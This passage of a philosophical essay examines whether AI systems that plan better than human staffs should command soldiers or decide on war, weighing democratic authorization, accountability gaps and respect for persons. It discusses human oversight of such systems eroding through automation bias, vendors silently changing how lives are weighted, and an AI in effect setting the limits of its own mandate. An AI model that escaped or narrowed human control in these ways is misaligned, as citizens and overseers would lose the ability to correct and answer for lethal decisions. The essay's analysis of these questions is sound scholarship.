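A bigger difficulty is that the right to be wrong belongs to leaders and holds against their officers, while the claim to human judgment would belong to the people at risk and hold against their leaders. A cabinet that always followed its generals' advice, or an AI's, would not violate Feaver's principle. To get from the leaders' right to the soldier's claim, a defender has to add that leaders hold the right in trust for the citizens and must use it themselves. Kant offers a reason for this, since he thinks the state needs the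 representatives' own assent before it may use anyone.

### Should civilians leave the fighting to professionals?

Some scholars and officers think that civilians should mostly stay out of decisions about how to fight. Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, calls them professional supremacists. They worry above all about ministers who micromanage a war. Civilian supremacists worry about wars that lack firm, well-informed civilian direction, and they want that direction to prevail when the military disagrees.

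Feaver tests both views against President George W. Bush's decision in late 2006 to send more troops to Iraq, known as the surge. Bush's key commanders recommended against it, so deferring to them would have meant no surge. But Feaver thinks that ignoring the military altogether might have provoked a revolt of the generals and destroyed political support for the surge at home. He concludes that Bush's mixture of the two approaches worked better than either would have alone. Feaver served on the National Security Council staff at the time, so he was not a detached observer.

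Eliot Cohen, a historian of wartime leadership, describes relations between politicians and generals as an "unequal dialogue". According to Maurer, Cohen treats the extent of civilian intervention in military matters as a question of prudence, not principle. His examples include Lincoln and Churchill, who involved themselves in operations and tactics. Blankshain notes that Cohen selected cases in which intervention turned out well, so they show that it can help but not that it usually does. If Cohen is right that the extent of intervention is a question of prudence, a minister would have little reason to intervene in Case A, where the AI's plans are better.

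More recently, Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, still calls the right to be wrong the principal norm for democracies, but he now thinks that his early work on civilian control was right enough in theory "but perhaps not in practice". After thirty years of American experience, he sees how much the norm strains military professionalism, and he wants scholars to give more attention to the norms that build trust between civilians and officers. A superior AI strategist might well add to the strain, because officers would have to carry out a cabinet's plan while knowing of a better one with a lower expected toll.

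### A vote to follow the machine

One objection to the democratic argument is that parliament could pass a law requiring the army to follow the AI's plans. Soldiers could then trace those plans back to their own votes, just as they can trace a general's orders. Legislatures have long left campaigns to unelected generals, and it is hard to see why they could not leave them to software.

A democracy also need not put every decision to a vote. Crooked Timber's *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy* (2013) calls it a fallacy to infer that because a state is democratic, each institution within it must be too. The essay recalls an Athenian assembly that ordered the execution of victorious naval commanders for not rescuing stranded sailors, though a storm had prevented the rescue. The law required a jury trial, but many in the assembly shouted that it was shocking not to let the people do whatever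 they wished.

LSE's *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?* argues that where experts exist, and citizens can trust a political authority to act on their advice, the moral reasons for democracy are likely to count for less as the stakes rise. Kant drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the state needed its citizens' consent because military service was so dangerous. The LSE essay's view is more plausible where people agree on what they want, and Kant's is more plausible where they do not.

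Kant would reject a law that let an AI decide whether to go to war, because he requires assent to each declaration. Legislators who voted for such a law would be assenting to future wars without knowing the enemy, the cause or the likely losses. But his requirement does not apply to a law that let an AI choose routes and targets in a war that parliament had already approved.

Much also depends on whether voters can reverse their decision. Suppose one law makes the AI's plans binding until a simple majority repeals it, and another gives the AI power over war and peace for fifty years and cannot be repealed. The first law resembles a patient's consent to treatment, which the patient can normally withdraw. Estlund argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that a doctor's right to make decisions about our bodies comes mainly from our consent. Under the second law, people who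 were children at the time of the vote would grow up, and perhaps go to war, under a power they never granted and could not revoke. Their position would be close to that of the subjects of Kant's monarch.

Democracies do bind themselves in less drastic ways, often for good reasons. The Athenian commanders would have been safer if the assembly had respected its own rule about juries. A parliament might similarly require a two-thirds majority to overrule the AI, so that a furious public could not rush the country into a destructive war. Such a rule makes the mandate harder to take back, but a later parliament could still repeal it.

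Being able to revoke an AI's mandate gives people less control over the start of a war than over its conduct. In Case A, a general who lost confidence in the system could go back to his staff's plans before the next battle. But if the AI starts a war on Monday and parliament repeals its mandate on Friday, the country is still at war. Repeal protects people from the AI's next decision, but the enemy may already be shelling them.

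A power to revoke may also be hard to use. Payne (2023) studies how civilian leaders during the Iraq War tried to avoid the political penalty for appearing to go against the military's wishes. A minister who overruled an AI with an excellent record, and then lost more soldiers than the AI had forecast, might face a larger penalty. Parliament could keep its legal power to revoke for decades without daring to use it. That would do little harm in Case A, where the AI's plans are better anyway, but in Case B the country would no longer be deciding what was worth fighting for.

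### Who decides what the province is worth

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) is about online platforms and other algorithms that connect people, but its three conditions for the proper use of algorithmic power also apply to war. The ends must be justified, the procedures must be legitimate, and the people using the power must have the authority to do so. A law that parliament could repeal might meet the conditions on procedure and authority, but it would not by itself show that the system was pursuing justified ends.

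In Case A, the government has already chosen the end and delegates only the choice of means. In Case B, the AI's recommendation depends on whether someone has valued the province at more or less than 1,800 lives. If an engineer at a defence contractor enters that number, the engineer has in effect made the decision that Kant reserved for the representatives.

Parliament could vote on the number, which would answer much of the objection. But it would have to set the number before knowing the circumstances. The value that citizens put on holding the province might rise if the enemy massacred people in the towns it took, or fall if the inhabitants voted to leave.

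Perhaps the AI could work out the value from citizens' opinions instead. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether experts or the people affected should choose the norms built into AI systems. One rule they discuss, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", is for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Someone using it gives each theory a weight, multiplies that weight by how good an option is according to the theory, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

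Suppose someone applied a similar rule to public opinion in Case B. Seventy per cent of citizens value the province at 500 lives and thirty per cent at 5,000. The weighted average is 0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,850, so the AI would recommend war. In a referendum, 70 per cent would vote to settle. Averaging gives weight to how strongly the minority feels, while a vote counts everyone equally. Choosing between them is a political decision, and citizens can ask who authorized that choice too. Steingrüber and Baum point out that democratic procedures face the same regress, since someone could reasonably reject the assumptions behind a free and equal vote.

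Steingrüber and Baum also suggest that an AI's norms coerce its users only if the users cannot easily switch to an alternative. Someone whose shopping assistant refuses to buy meat can use another assistant or walk to the shop, but a conscript cannot choose an army with a different system. They attribute any such coercion to the people who set the norms, with the machine as their instrument. The conscript's complaint in Case B would then be against whoever set the value of the province.

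Ends and means are not always easy to separate. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) notes that civilians tend to see a larger deployment as a greater risk, because it uses up political capital and puts more troops in combat, while officers see it as protection against mission failure and unnecessary casualties. The right force size therefore depends partly on which risks matter most, even though it looks like a question of means.

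Feaver (2015), in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations*, doubts that anyone can fix in advance the boundary between the decisions civilian leaders keep and those they delegate. He thinks the leaders draw it themselves and may move it later. This is a good reason to keep an AI's mandate revocable even when it covers only means. An AI that sorted questions into political and technical ones would be setting the limits of its own mandate.

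The argument is nevertheless much stronger in Case B than in Case A. In Case A, democratic authorization need not lead to any additional deaths, because parliament can approve the use of the AI and the general can order the AI's plan. Insisting on the staff's plan would not make the operation any more democratic.

In Case B, a vote may lead to war and 1,800 more expected deaths. It would be misleading to say that all of these deaths are for the sake of democracy, since those who voted for war thought the province was worth the loss of life. A citizen who thought it worth 500 lives could still say that the vote had led to far too many deaths. The procedure may also cause deaths through delay. If debate takes two days while enemy shelling kills 50 people a day, 100 people die before the result is known, whichever way the vote goes.

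### People who authorized no one

If the country in Case B is a dictatorship, its citizens have a complaint against any war the dictator starts, but no democratic reason to prefer his judgment to the AI's, because he has no more authorization than it does. If he lets the AI choose and it settles, 1,800 fewer people are expected to die and nobody loses a vote. So the argument from democratic authorization gives people a claim to a decision by those they have authorized, and supports human judgment only because their representatives are human. If voters knowingly chose an AI system as their representative, a defender of human judgment would need another reason why it could not serve.

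An elected leader who bypasses the legislature has a mandate from the voters but not their representatives' assent to each war, so by Kant's standard the soldiers have a complaint before any AI is involved. Maurer writes that American presidents have almost limitless authority to use force as long as they judge that certain formal conditions are met, and that the courts hardly review that judgment. An AI could make things worse if a president offered its forecast to the public as a substitute for a vote.

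Maurer himself writes about force used at home against citizens' rights. He argues that when the other checks on a president fail, only the officials and officers who carry out the president's orders can restrain him, and he proposes a law to protect senior officers who defy the president in a narrow range of cases. An army that replaced much of its staff with software would have fewer people who could refuse. This is an instrumental reason for keeping humans in the chain of command, so it is one of the benefits already counted in the hard case.

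Foreign civilians have not authorized either side's decisions about them. Suppose the besieged city lies abroad. One plan is expected to kill 300 soldiers and 50 inhabitants, and another 250 soldiers and 500 inhabitants. A parliament that answers only to its own voters might prefer the second plan because it kills fewer soldiers, even though it kills more people in total. Its vote would give the assent that Kant requires on behalf of the soldiers, but not on behalf of the inhabitants.

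Steingrüber and Baum mention the more inclusive possibility that everyone affected by an AI system, directly or indirectly, helps to decide its norms. Taken literally, this would give the inhabitants a say in how the AI weighs their deaths against those of soldiers. A country at war is unlikely to organise such a vote, and people under siege could hardly take part in one. The inhabitants would have good reason to prefer an AI that gave their deaths equal weight over an elected cabinet that did not.

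## The argument from accountability

Accountability means having to explain a decision and facing possible blame, punishment or removal for it. A state can owe this even to people who have no vote, so the inhabitants of a besieged city can demand that the government whose army is fighting in their streets answer for their dead. Defenders of human judgment fear that accountability would disappear if an AI made decisions that risk people's lives.

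Suppose a soldier in Case A dies at a bridge while carrying out the AI's plan. His mother may want the army to explain why it sent him there, and he might have wanted the explanation himself before he went. She may want to know who is to blame and, if someone was careless, to see that person dismissed or imprisoned. She will probably want the army not to repeat the mistake. She may also need money, but military pensions already support bereaved families whether or not anyone is found to be at fault.

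A defender of human judgment has to show that the state owes the people affected an explanation, someone to take the blame and an effort to prevent a repetition, and that it cannot provide these unless a human made the decision. Hardly anyone denies that the state owes them at least an explanation. It is much less clear that a general must choose the plan himself in order to explain it, take the blame for it or prevent a repetition.

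### Whom bereaved parents may blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that machines can leave nobody to blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers an autonomous weapon that commits what would normally count as a war crime. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths that occur in it.
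2. If an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are those who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, and the more autonomous it is, the less fair it is to blame them for what it does.
4. Blaming the officer would mean holding him entirely responsible for actions he did not control.
5. Nobody can punish a machine, so nobody can hold it responsible.
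6. So no one is responsible for these deaths, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Danaher (2017) calls this the classic statement of the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the decision (*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) helped extend the question from weapons to command. They expect armies to develop as Amazon's warehouses have, with software deciding what to do and people doing the physical work. AI is already better at choosing targets than robots are at loading guns or clearing buildings, so it is easier to replace the officer than the infantryman. In the long run, an AI might do a general's job. They ask whom parents may blame when a machine sends their children to die in battle, and they suspect that the law, if not morality, will settle the matter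 by holding a human further up the chain of command responsible.

Step 4 is less convincing for a plan than for a weapon. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack, but the general in Case A can read the plan before anyone marches. If the plan sends tanks over a bridge that cannot bear them and he never asked about the bridge, the parents may blame him. Blaming him becomes harder as the AI improves, because a plan might depend on thousands of details that no officer could check in time. The general would then know little more than that the system's plans usually work. The parents could blame him for trusting the system if its record was bad, but hardly if it was excellent.

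But they would probably have no one to blame if an equally careful human staff had drawn up the plan, either. Even the best available plan in Case A leads to 300 expected deaths. A surgeon who operates flawlessly is responsible for the operation, but she is not to blame if the patient dies. Sparrow's first step is plausible if it requires someone who is responsible in this sense, but much less plausible if it requires someone to blame for every death.

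Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports a more radical answer by Daniel Tigard. Tigard thinks that if neither the machine nor any human is a fitting target for blame, the demand for someone to blame is mistaken and there is no responsibility gap to fill. That seems right about people killed by lightning, but a state sent the soldier to the bridge, and consulting a machine first does not excuse it from answering his mother's question.

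Leaders might still try to avoid responsibility. Erskine and Miller worry that people who think of AI systems as almost human will imagine that the systems can bear responsibility, which would let political and military leaders escape moral blame. Responsibility can also be hard to trace when many people are involved. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, note that when a system fails, people commonly blame its design or its users and overlook the integrators, who fit it into the existing organisation and ought to make sure that its users understand its output.

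### Naming someone in advance

In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht proposes that states decide beforehand who will answer for their AI in decisions to go to war. "Proxy responsibility" means that one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another that cannot bear it. Sienknecht wants an AI oversight body to take part in the decision so that others can attribute this responsibility to individuals. A conference talk on the same idea, *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), justifies it on the grounds that it is ethically unacceptable for anyone to be able to use lethal violence with no one responsible to blame for wrongdoing.

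Armies may need less innovation than this suggests. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Under the existing criminal law doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to adapt this doctrine, along with accessory liability, to decision-support systems such as Lavender and Gospel, which they discuss in a case study of the Gaza conflict. They prefer this to strict liability, which does not require proof of fault.

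These doctrines could help the inhabitants of the besieged city if the AI's plan led to crimes against them. They would do little for the soldier's mother, because a commander who loses his own soldiers in a lawful attack has not committed a war crime, however bad the plan was.

People sometimes answer for things that were not their fault. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and an official inquiry later found that it would not be justified in blaming the government for the invasion. A member of an AI oversight body could resign in the same way, and this might satisfy a public demand for a resignation. But if the parents blame her for the plan itself, they blame her for something she neither made nor could have foreseen. Danaher cites a similar worry about self-driving cars, whose users can become "moral crumple zones"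 that absorb the blame for a technology they did not design.

Punishing an innocent proxy would be worse. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the objection that an autonomous robot may leave "no appropriate subject of punishment". Sending the proxy to prison would not answer this objection, because she is not an appropriate subject either.

Her position is better if the office gives her real duties, such as testing the system and suspending it when its forecasts start to go wrong. The parents may then blame her if she skips the tests, and a court may punish her if she hides the results. This would be ordinary responsibility for doing a job badly. It would not cover deaths that occurred despite careful supervision, but in those cases nobody has done anything wrong.

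In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) argue more strictly that nothing should have freedom of action unless it can recognise the same right in others and is subject to blame or punishment for undermining their rights. Their principle seems to exclude automated self-defence, but it doesn't obviously exclude the AI in Case A, which does nothing until a general gives an order.

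A human who is accountable for the AI can probably make sure the army learns from its mistakes, if she has the power to get the system changed. Dismissing a careless general may teach other generals to take more care, or to hide their mistakes better. Engineers can correct a known error in every copy of a program at once, but an unknown error will also be in every copy.

It may be hard to tell whether there was an error at all. Müller and colleagues compare AI advice on war with cryptography. An army can learn that its code has failed when the enemy reads its messages and acts on them. Nobody can check a pre-emptive strike in this way, but that is true whether a president orders the strike on a hunch or an AI recommends it.

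### Giving reasons for a war

Opaque AI threatens explanation more than it threatens blame. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) considers a case in which a computer decides someone's application. The applicant probably cannot ask for reasons, and even specialists may be unable to explain the output. Even with an explanation, the applicant could not challenge the computer and might not know whom else to petition.

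States have to justify themselves to many people. Erskine and Miller note that a state is expected to offer a compelling justification for starting or continuing a war, and that Russia and Israel have both tried to justify theirs. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which they also mention, could compare what ministers had told the public with the intelligence they had received. It found that the ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. If a machine-learning system had supplied the case for war, the inquiry might have found only a recommendation and a probability.

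In Case A, the general can explain much of his decision by citing the system's record. He could tell the soldier's mother that the AI's plans lose a quarter fewer soldiers than his staff's. Doctors give patients reasons of this kind. For generations they used anaesthetics because they knew the drugs worked, without fully understanding how. The mother would learn why the general trusted the plan, but not why the plan involved her son crossing that particular bridge.

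A record is not enough in Case B. The inhabitants of the province want to know why it was judged not worth defending, and only whoever set the province's value can give them reasons. If that value came out of the system's training, perhaps nobody can give them reasons.

Sarah Logan (2026), who works on international relations at the Australian National University, thinks that the search for accountable AI relies too heavily on documents. Bureaucracies keep minutes and memoranda that let people find out later who decided what. The Truman presidential library, for example, holds more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. An AI produces no comparable record of its deliberations. Logan's alternative to extracting one is to look at how the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia established responsibility when documents were lacking and its judges did not fully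 understand the technology behind the evidence.

The tribunal relied partly on corroboration. In the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, survivors' accounts of mass executions agreed with shell casings, the contents of graves and aerial photographs. The tribunal also let each side contest the other's evidence. In another trial the defence called experts to attack the prosecution's use of DNA to identify victims, and the judges concluded that the challenge had only strengthened the case that the method was reliable. Sometimes the judges trusted the source, as when they admitted satellite images that the United States had supplied on condition that nobody discussed in court how it had made them.

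Applied to war, Logan's proposal would have governments compare an AI's output with information from other sources, and perhaps have competing systems argue for alternatives. Officials would also examine where the training data came from. They could do all of this before the decision as well as after it. A cabinet that had made these checks could explain why it believed the forecast without claiming to know how the system reached it.

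The comparison with the tribunal is weaker when the AI is making a prediction, because the judges were studying past crimes that had left bodies as evidence. Logan also notes that outsiders can obstruct a challenge, as the United States did by keeping its methods secret. A company might do the same by calling its model a trade secret.

A current language model can give a fluent explanation of why it recommended a settlement, but that explanation is another output of the model, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model arrived at the recommendation. Erskine and Miller go further and say that such models are not designed to seek the truth and always make things up, even when the result matches reality.

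An explanation that people can check for themselves seems to have value even when a machine produces it. A mathematical proof is valid whoever wrote it and however they found it. If a system predicts that the northern bridge will collapse under tanks, engineers can inspect the bridge, and the general can then give its condition as his own reason. A claim that the enemy has an 80 per cent chance of attacking is much harder to check. An experienced officer may also sense an ambush without being able to say how, but a parliament can question him and form a view of his honesty.

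### Danaher's case for leaving some gaps open

Danaher doubts that every responsibility gap is bad. He argues that some choices are tragic because obligations or values conflict and neither outweighs the other. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients violates an obligation to one of them whatever she does, and her regret may be appropriate even if she chose as well as anyone could. Danaher draws on Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman, who think that such conflicts leave a moral "remainder".

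People can pretend that a tragic choice was not tragic, take responsibility for it, or delegate it. Danaher sees costs in each. Pretending requires self-deception. Taking responsibility exposes people to excessive guilt and to punishment by others who would have chosen differently. Delegating to another person may only move the distress, as Facebook does when it pays moderators to look at disturbing posts so that its users don't have to. Machines, as far as anyone can tell, do not suffer from making such choices. Delegating to them could therefore spare everyone the distress, provided people accept the resulting gap in responsibility and do not insist on tracing it back to a human.

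His conditions are that the choice really is tragic, that the system is reliable and sensitive to the values at stake, and that people do not delegate so much that they lose their own ability to make moral decisions.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating does not reduce responsibility. He thinks hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate may be blameless even when the resulting choice is not, and that people should not always bear responsibility for tragic choices. He admits that people could use this argument to evade responsibility, and cites Facebook's refusal to accept responsibility for antisemitic advertising categories that its algorithm had generated. He wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate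 it. If serious and unexpected harm follows, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without holding anyone liable.

Case A does not meet his first condition, because there is no competing obligation to use the staff's plan. A better example of a tragic choice is choosing between a plan that spares more soldiers and one that spares more of the city's inhabitants. Either decision would haunt many officers. Letting a machine decide might spare them that distress, and might also prevent a court-martial from punishing an officer for a decision that had no good alternative.

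The families would not gain as much. The inhabitants could accept that no officer deserved to go to prison and still want someone to tell them why the army was willing to accept their deaths to achieve its aim. Danaher thinks it can sometimes be better to leave such trade-offs unstated, and that an opaque system may then be preferable to a transparent one. Opacity may be tolerable when a hospital divides its budget, but it conflicts with a state's duty to justify killing people. It would also lose one advantage of using a machine in Case B. A cabinet can avoid saying how many lives it thinks the province is worth, but if someone has to enter a number, citizens can ask to see it.

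### How often leaders answer for wars

The argument from accountability compares AI with leaders who answer for their decisions, but real leaders often do not. George W. Bush and Tony Blair both won re-election after invading Iraq. The British inquiry into the war did not report until 2016, and no court tried either of them for the invasion. Since the trials in Nuremberg and Tokyo after the Second World War, no international court has convicted a leader of the crime of starting a war.

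Leaders are perhaps more likely to suffer for losing a war than for starting one wrongly. Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, fell from power within days of his army's surrender in the Falklands. A military court later sentenced him to prison for mishandling the war, not for the invasion. After the 1973 war, an Israeli commission cleared Prime Minister Golda Meir of direct responsibility for the country's lack of preparation and recommended dismissing the army's chief of staff. Public anger helped to force Meir out too.

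Mistakes in combat often go unpunished too. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Kevin Jon Heller rejects the accountability objection to autonomous weapons by comparing their mistakes with human ones. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a pilot who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks will usually not be guilty of one. If a machine makes the same mistake, the victims' families are no worse off in court than if a pilot had made it.

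A defender can reply that people have a claim to accountable leaders even if governments regularly violate it, just as they have a claim not to be tortured in countries where the police torture people. This is a good reason to hold more inquiries and trials but a weaker reason to accept additional deaths, because people would die for the sake of accountability that their families might never receive.

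### One hundred deaths for someone to blame

In Case A, the army can use the AI's plan and still have a general who answers for ordering it. Accountability counts against the plan only if it means that parents must be able to blame whoever wrote the plan. A general who rejected the AI's plan on that ground would have to tell his soldiers that about one in a hundred of them will die so that their parents can blame a staff officer. Few soldiers would accept that risk, and the policy would leave 100 more families grieving.

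Fear of blame may make staff officers more careful, but the 400 expected deaths under their plan already take this into account. The remaining benefit is being able to blame someone who deserves it, and most deaths in a well-planned battle are nobody's fault. If the staff makes a blameworthy mistake in one battle out of ten (an invented rate), an army that always rejected the AI's plans would lose, on average, 1,000 more soldiers for each battle in which the parents of the dead could justly blame the planners. If the authorities held someone to account for only half of such mistakes, the army would lose 2,000 more soldiers for each mistake that someone answered for.

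Other fields treat safety as much more important than blame. Vaccines occasionally cause serious injuries that are nobody's fault, and several countries compensate the victims from public funds. It would be absurd to go back to a more dangerous vaccine because careless factory workers caused its injuries and the victims could sue them.

A pre-emptive strike is a harder test, because the people owed an explanation are not the people the AI protects. Suppose that a system with an excellent record forecasts a 90 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 citizens. Striking first would prevent the attack but kill 300 people on the other side. Waiting would mean 900 expected deaths, so the strike seems to save 600 lives. But the cabinet cannot explain the forecast, and there is a 10 per cent chance that no attack was coming. The soldiers in Case A have good reason to accept the system's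 record as an explanation, because using the system gives each of them a better chance of coming home, but the families of the 300 have no such reason.

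## The argument from respect for persons

The 300 people who would die in the pre-emptive strike have no vote in the country that attacks them, and they gain nothing from its AI. If they have a claim to human judgment, they must have it simply because they are people. Arguments from respect for persons try to establish such a claim, which would protect foreign civilians and enemy soldiers as well as a country's own troops.

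At least four different arguments are called the argument from respect for persons. Respect might require that whoever risks a person's life treat that person as an end, that power over people be responsive to reasons, that those who send others to die know what death is, or that nobody rank humans below machines. Sparrow and Henschke's article on soldiers under AI command contains all but the argument about knowing what death is, and it also makes a strong case for AI command.

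### Why an army might let machines command

Sparrow and Henschke reply to the American analyst Paul Scharre, who compares teams of humans and machines to centaurs, with a human head directing a powerful body. They expect many teams to look more like minotaurs, with the machine directing the humans, and think there will often be an ethical imperative to create them. A machine that plans faster can prevent friendly fire and give the enemy fewer chances to shoot, and commanders owe their troops protection from unnecessary risk. A country with a just cause also has strong moral reasons to field as powerful an army as it can, and Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaurs to defeat centaurs.

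Sparrow and Henschke doubt that AI will remain an adviser for long. People tend to trust a reliable system too much (automation bias). A squad's AI may also combine information from many sensors, so a soldier who ignores its advice could endanger everyone around her. Over time the advice could in effect become orders, without any government having decided that machines should command. Sparrow and Henschke suspect this may already be true of C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. An operator has to authorize each target, but he is unlikely to contradict the computer.

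Supporters of AI command base their case largely on what an army owes its soldiers. Not wasting people's lives is one way of respecting them, so a defender of human command can't treat that case as only a calculation of lives saved.

### Using people as cannon fodder

One worry is that an AI general might use soldiers as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more powerful unmanned system. Sparrow and Henschke point out that if the worry is about wasted lives, evidence should eventually settle it. Case A assumes that the evidence has done so. The remaining objection is that machines should never make decisions in which human lives are at stake. Sparrow and Henschke connect this objection with Kant's principle that we must always treat people as ends and not solely as means.

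This argument has three premises. Whoever sends a soldier into mortal danger must treat him as an end. Treating him as an end means recognising that he has free will and purposes of his own, and letting this limit what one does with him. A machine cannot recognise these. The conclusion is that a soldier whom a machine sends to the bridge is being used merely as a tool.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will not keep. The man uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not possibly agree to this treatment. The soldiers in Case A could easily agree to the AI's plan, since it serves their own aims better than the staff's plan does.

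Perhaps respect also requires the right attitude in whoever gives the order. If the AI is a tool, like a map, it doesn't treat the soldiers in any way, and the general's attitude is the one that counts. He may have chosen the AI's plan because he respects the soldiers. If the AI is enough of an agent to use people, it might also be able to respect them.

The argument therefore needs an agent that can use people but cannot respect them. This isn't absurd, since some psychopaths seem to fit the description. A human general might care nothing for his soldiers but plan battles brilliantly because he enjoys the puzzle. He would lack a virtue, and his troops might well dislike him. But it is hard to believe that the army would wrong them by keeping him if a kinder replacement would lose 100 more of them.

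### The kind master

The republican tradition in political philosophy, which Philip Pettit has done most to revive, is harder to answer by pointing to good results. Republicans think that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind whenever he liked. They object to arbitrary power even when its holder uses it well. Laws need not be arbitrary in this sense if they come from deliberation that tracks citizens' interests.

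Sparrow and Henschke see how this could apply to AI. On this argument, power is arbitrary unless those who hold it take part in giving and responding to reasons. Machines cannot do this, so a machine that commands soldiers dominates them, however few of them it loses.

Sparrow and Henschke then concede that the Kantian and republican objections apply to human commanders too. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and their superiors arguably already hold arbitrary power over them. One hopes that officers use this power only in ways they could justify to each soldier in terms of his own interests, but military necessity sometimes prevents this. Sparrow and Henschke therefore see little difference between being commanded by a machine and being commanded by a human.

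The concession seems slightly too generous. An officer's power is not wholly arbitrary, because a court-martial can punish him for abusing it, and a private who has seen mines on the road can try to change his mind. Soldiers might have a claim to similar protection from an AI, but an army could provide much of it by feeding soldiers' reports into the system and letting an officer suspend a plan. The AI might act on the private's report sooner than a busy staff would. Sparrow and Henschke hope that human officers would command any AI squad leader, and they presume that civilians would set the aims of any AI general. Human oversight protects soldiers only if those people are willing to overrule the system, which automation bias makes doubtful.

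Soldiers may have more to fear from the people who control the machine than from the machine itself. Erskine and Miller summarise an argument by Miah Hammond-Errey that the infrastructure of AI concentrates power in American technology companies, which could undermine the autonomy of states that rely on AI when deciding whether to use force. If a company could change how the planner weighs soldiers' lives through an update that nobody in the army noticed, the soldiers would be dominated, in the ordinary sense, by people they could not hold to account. The remedy would be public control over the supplier, which would not require the army to accept a worse plan.

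The republican argument is more convincing in Case B. A country that gave up a province, or went to war for one, because of a system it could not argue with would be in much the same position as the slave, even if the system always chose well. But the republican argument adds little to the argument from democratic authorization, and neither argument gives anyone a reason to prefer a dictator to the machine.

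### Knowing what death is

Many people would say that a machine should not send anyone to die because it doesn't know what dying is. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a 2024 podcast by Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, Sparrow says that computers will not be "wracked by regret". Danaher counted this lack of distress as an advantage in tragic choices, but here it is an objection to letting machines make them.

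Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, apply a version of the idea to courts. They think that in a democracy, people who judge others should also be open to judgment. A juror who convicts a thief knows she might one day be a defendant herself, which gives her verdict a "there but for the grace of god" quality. The verdict becomes an act of self-rule, in which citizens judge one another. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, because a machine that cannot stand trial cannot take part in this self-rule.

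In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that their reason for human judgment would still apply if machines became superior in every utilitarian sense, as the hard case assumes. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy can't be automated, even in principle.

A lieutenant who leads her platoon over the bridge meets this standard. A general who plans the attack from a headquarters far behind the front meets it mainly by remembering his time as a lieutenant. George II was the last British king to lead troops in battle, at Dettingen in 1743. A sixty-year-old minister can send conscripts to war without facing conscription herself. If role-reversibility is a condition of respect, most governments have violated it for centuries. A defender could relax the standard and ask only that leaders be mortal and able to imagine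 losing a child. Almost any human would meet that standard, but leaders would no longer have to share the risk, and that shared risk is what made the courtroom argument persuasive.

Mercy is also less relevant to a country's own soldiers than to people on trial. A merciful judge spares someone a punishment he deserves, and the soldiers in Case A have done nothing to deserve one. They need their commanders to take care of them. Mercy is more relevant to an exhausted enemy who is trying to get away.

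Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. This seems right about at least one of its uses in war. Sharing the danger discourages leaders from sacrificing lives for their own glory or promotion, but the superior AI strategist would not need this deterrent because it pursues only the goals people set for it. Sharing danger also creates loyalty between officers and troops, which the lieutenant can still build by crossing the bridge with her platoon when the plan comes from an AI.

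Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed a more direct way for a leader to learn what death is. According to Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice*, he made the proposal in "Preventing Nuclear War", a 1981 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. As Boing Boing (2015) describes it, the launch codes would be inside a young volunteer's chest, and the president would have to cut them out before starting a nuclear war. Fisher worried that a president might otherwise treat the decision as abstract and approve "SIOP Plan One", a name that kept the deaths at a distance.

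The web page *roger fisher on proxy murder* quotes Fisher's account of how friends in the Pentagon reacted, including the objection that killing someone "would distort the President's judgment" and that he might never push the button. Fisher plainly thought that a president who could not bring himself to kill one man did not understand what it meant to kill tens of millions.

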